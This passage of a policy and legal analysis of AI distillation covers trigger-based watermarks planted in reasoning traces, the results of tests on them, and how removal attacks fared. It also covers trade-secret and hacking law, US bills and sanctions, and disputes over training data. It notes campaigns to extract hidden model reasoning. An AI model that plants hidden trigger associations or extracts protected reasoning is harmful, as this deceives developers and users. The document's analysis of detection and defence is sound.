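A developer that can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it afterwards. Ma and colleagues also used their rewriter to insert a secret association between a trigger and a target into 10% of the traces. A student model trained on the traces learns this association, so the developer can later give a suspected copy the trigger and check its replies for the target.

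A false alarm is a detection in a model that never trained on the marked text. Ma and colleagues compared five watermarks on GSM8K, with 100 trials for each. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama student after 5 and 20 test questions.

| Type of watermark | Copies detected | False alarms | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 94%, then 100% | 76%, then 100% | 88.8% |
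| A hidden signal in token probabilities | 1%, then 6% | 2%, then 16% | 69.0% |
| Favouring a secret list of tokens | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 71.2% |
| Inserting a fixed message | 77%, then 100% | 0%, then 2% | 88.8% |
| Trace rewriting with a trigger | 100%, then 100% | 0%, then 2% | 91.0% |

A watermark test that flags every model that isn't a copy is useless as evidence, no matter how many copies it detects. The trigger method did much better, with no false alarms on the two other student models, although it needed 20 questions to detect a smaller Llama reliably.

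Those low false-alarm rates are uncertain. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The trials also repeated the test on only three models, while a court would want to know how often it falsely flags unrelated models. A developer could reduce the risk by planting several associations. If each had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of two both giving one would be 0.04%.

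Ma and colleagues also tried to remove the watermark. It survived all three attacks, but a copier could use stronger ones. One attack deleted the three tokens on either side of every equals sign, which removed numbers the 8B student needed to learn mathematics and cut its accuracy from 72.7% to about 20%. Ma and colleagues did not test rewriting by a capable language model, which defeated the stylistic defence.

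Even a perfect watermark proves only that the developer's text reached the student model, which may have happened through conversations posted online or another distilled model. To show wrongdoing, the developer would still need evidence of how the text got there, such as account records.

### What the law protects

In the United States, a developer that takes care to keep its weights, architecture and training recipes secret can protect them as trade secrets. Someone who steals the weight files therefore clearly risks liability. An outsider who infers the architecture from the model's ordinary answers is in a better legal position, because the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. How the developer chooses and filters training text can also be a trade secret, but most of the text belongs to other people. If a model recites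 a passage from a novel, the copyright owner may have a claim, but the developer gains no rights to the passage.

Because the developer gives the model's answers to users, it relies mainly on its terms of service to protect them. Jiang notes that providers' terms explicitly forbid distillation. But the terms bind only those who agree to them, and a company that buys saved conversations from a data vendor may never have done so. Someone who opens accounts under false names has agreed to them, but the developer must identify that person and then enforce a judgment, perhaps in China. It would also have to show what the breach cost it, when nobody can measure how much the copied answers improved the rival's model.

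Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary on the website of the Institute for Law and AI, explains why stronger rights are a poor fit:

- **Copyright** can cover a developer's software, but distillation doesn't copy the software. An AI system can't be an author, so its answers have copyright only if a human contributed enough to them. Giving developers the copyright would let them control text they didn't write.
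- **Patents** cover inventions, and training on a model's answers doesn't in itself copy a patented design or use a patented method. The leading developers haven't claimed that it does.
- **Trade-secret law** requires reasonable efforts at secrecy, while anyone with an account can get ordinary answers.

The best reply is based on trade-secret law. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a company had published life insurance quotes online that anyone could look up one at a time. A competitor's software collected them in bulk, and a federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim to proceed. By analogy, each of Claude's answers may be public, but 151 million of them, collected through disguised accounts, may reveal something that no ordinary customer could learn. Sokhansanj answers that the case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. The distinction is fair, because the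 insurance quotes were entries in the database, whereas a model's answers are new text, and collecting them doesn't reproduce its weights.

Sokhansanj's argument is weaker for hidden reasoning. In the July 2026 commentary, Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if copiers could obtain full private reasoning or token probabilities, but says there was no evidence of this. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both described large campaigns to extract reasoning, and Panfilov and colleagues have recovered readable traces from encrypted blocks. A developer can point to its encryption and classifiers as reasonable efforts at secrecy, but that doesn't guarantee it would win in court. The only lawsuit Sokhansanj mentions over whether tricking a model into revealing information is trade-secret theft was settled before the court decided the question.

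Sokhansanj sees more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Act as covering people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. Breaking the terms of service alone is therefore generally not enough to violate the Act. But someone copying a model who returns under a false identity after the company has cut off their access may well violate it. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had used others' credentials to extract protected records from a public website.

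### Bills and sanctions

CNAS considers distillation a security threat and says policymakers "cannot wait for complete information to act". It argues that Chinese security agencies already use models from DeepSeek and other developers, and that more capable copies would make attacks on American infrastructure faster and harder to detect. Sokhansanj wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to find out first how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities. Sokhansanj's doubts rest partly on DeepSeek's success despite its low February count. Anthropic's July count is far higher.

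The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. CNAS defines the problem as unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary, and Sokhansanj also wants to target fake accounts and help companies share information about them. CNAS gives a good reason for sharing, which is that a copier can reach the same model through its developer, a cloud provider or a reseller, and each sees only some of the requests. Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises customers not to show their prompts and answers to the models' developers. The two sides disagree mainly over how much evidence the government needs before it goes further, and whether developers should gain new rights over their models' output.

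So far, the US government has issued accusations and proposals. In April 2026, the White House science office published a memorandum on industrial-scale distillation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would direct the government to identify and punish foreign copiers, including through sanctions. It had not become law as of November 15, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged its passage.

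In October, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The institute would first have to define a distillation attack in a way that excludes the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

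Hansen also wants the government to put the accused Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to foreign organisations. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had not done so over distillation by mid-October. Sokhansanj expects sanctions to work better as a punishment or a foreign-policy tool than as a way to stop the copying. That seems right, since the companies already buy access through intermediaries.

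Pat Harrigan, the Republican sponsor of the October bill, told Johnson that China could stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5% to 10% of what they spend. His cost estimate is probably too low, because a copier can't avoid some training costs.

### Training on other people's work

American developers also face accusations of taking training material without paying for it. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports claims by two publishers and a group of authors that the companies behind Grok trained it on pirated books. Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft* describes music publishers' accusations that Anthropic took lyrics and sheet music by scraping websites and scanning printed copies. Critics ask why a company that trained on other people's writing without permission should be able to stop others from training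 on its model's answers.

Developers can reply that they sell a model's answers under terms the buyer accepted, and that the buyer used those answers to build a direct competitor. Much of the text on the web came with no agreement of this kind. The reply is a reasonable argument for enforcing contracts and punishing fraud, and what a developer did to authors doesn't excuse a rival's use of fake accounts.

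The training investment is a much weaker argument for a new property right. Authors own the copyright in their books, while a model's answer may have no owner under current law, so authors have the better legal claim. Sokhansanj adds that developers have benefited from open-source software, published research and their own users' data. A law that let developers learn from everyone else but stopped others from learning from their models would concentrate AI in the few companies that already have the most computing power and data.
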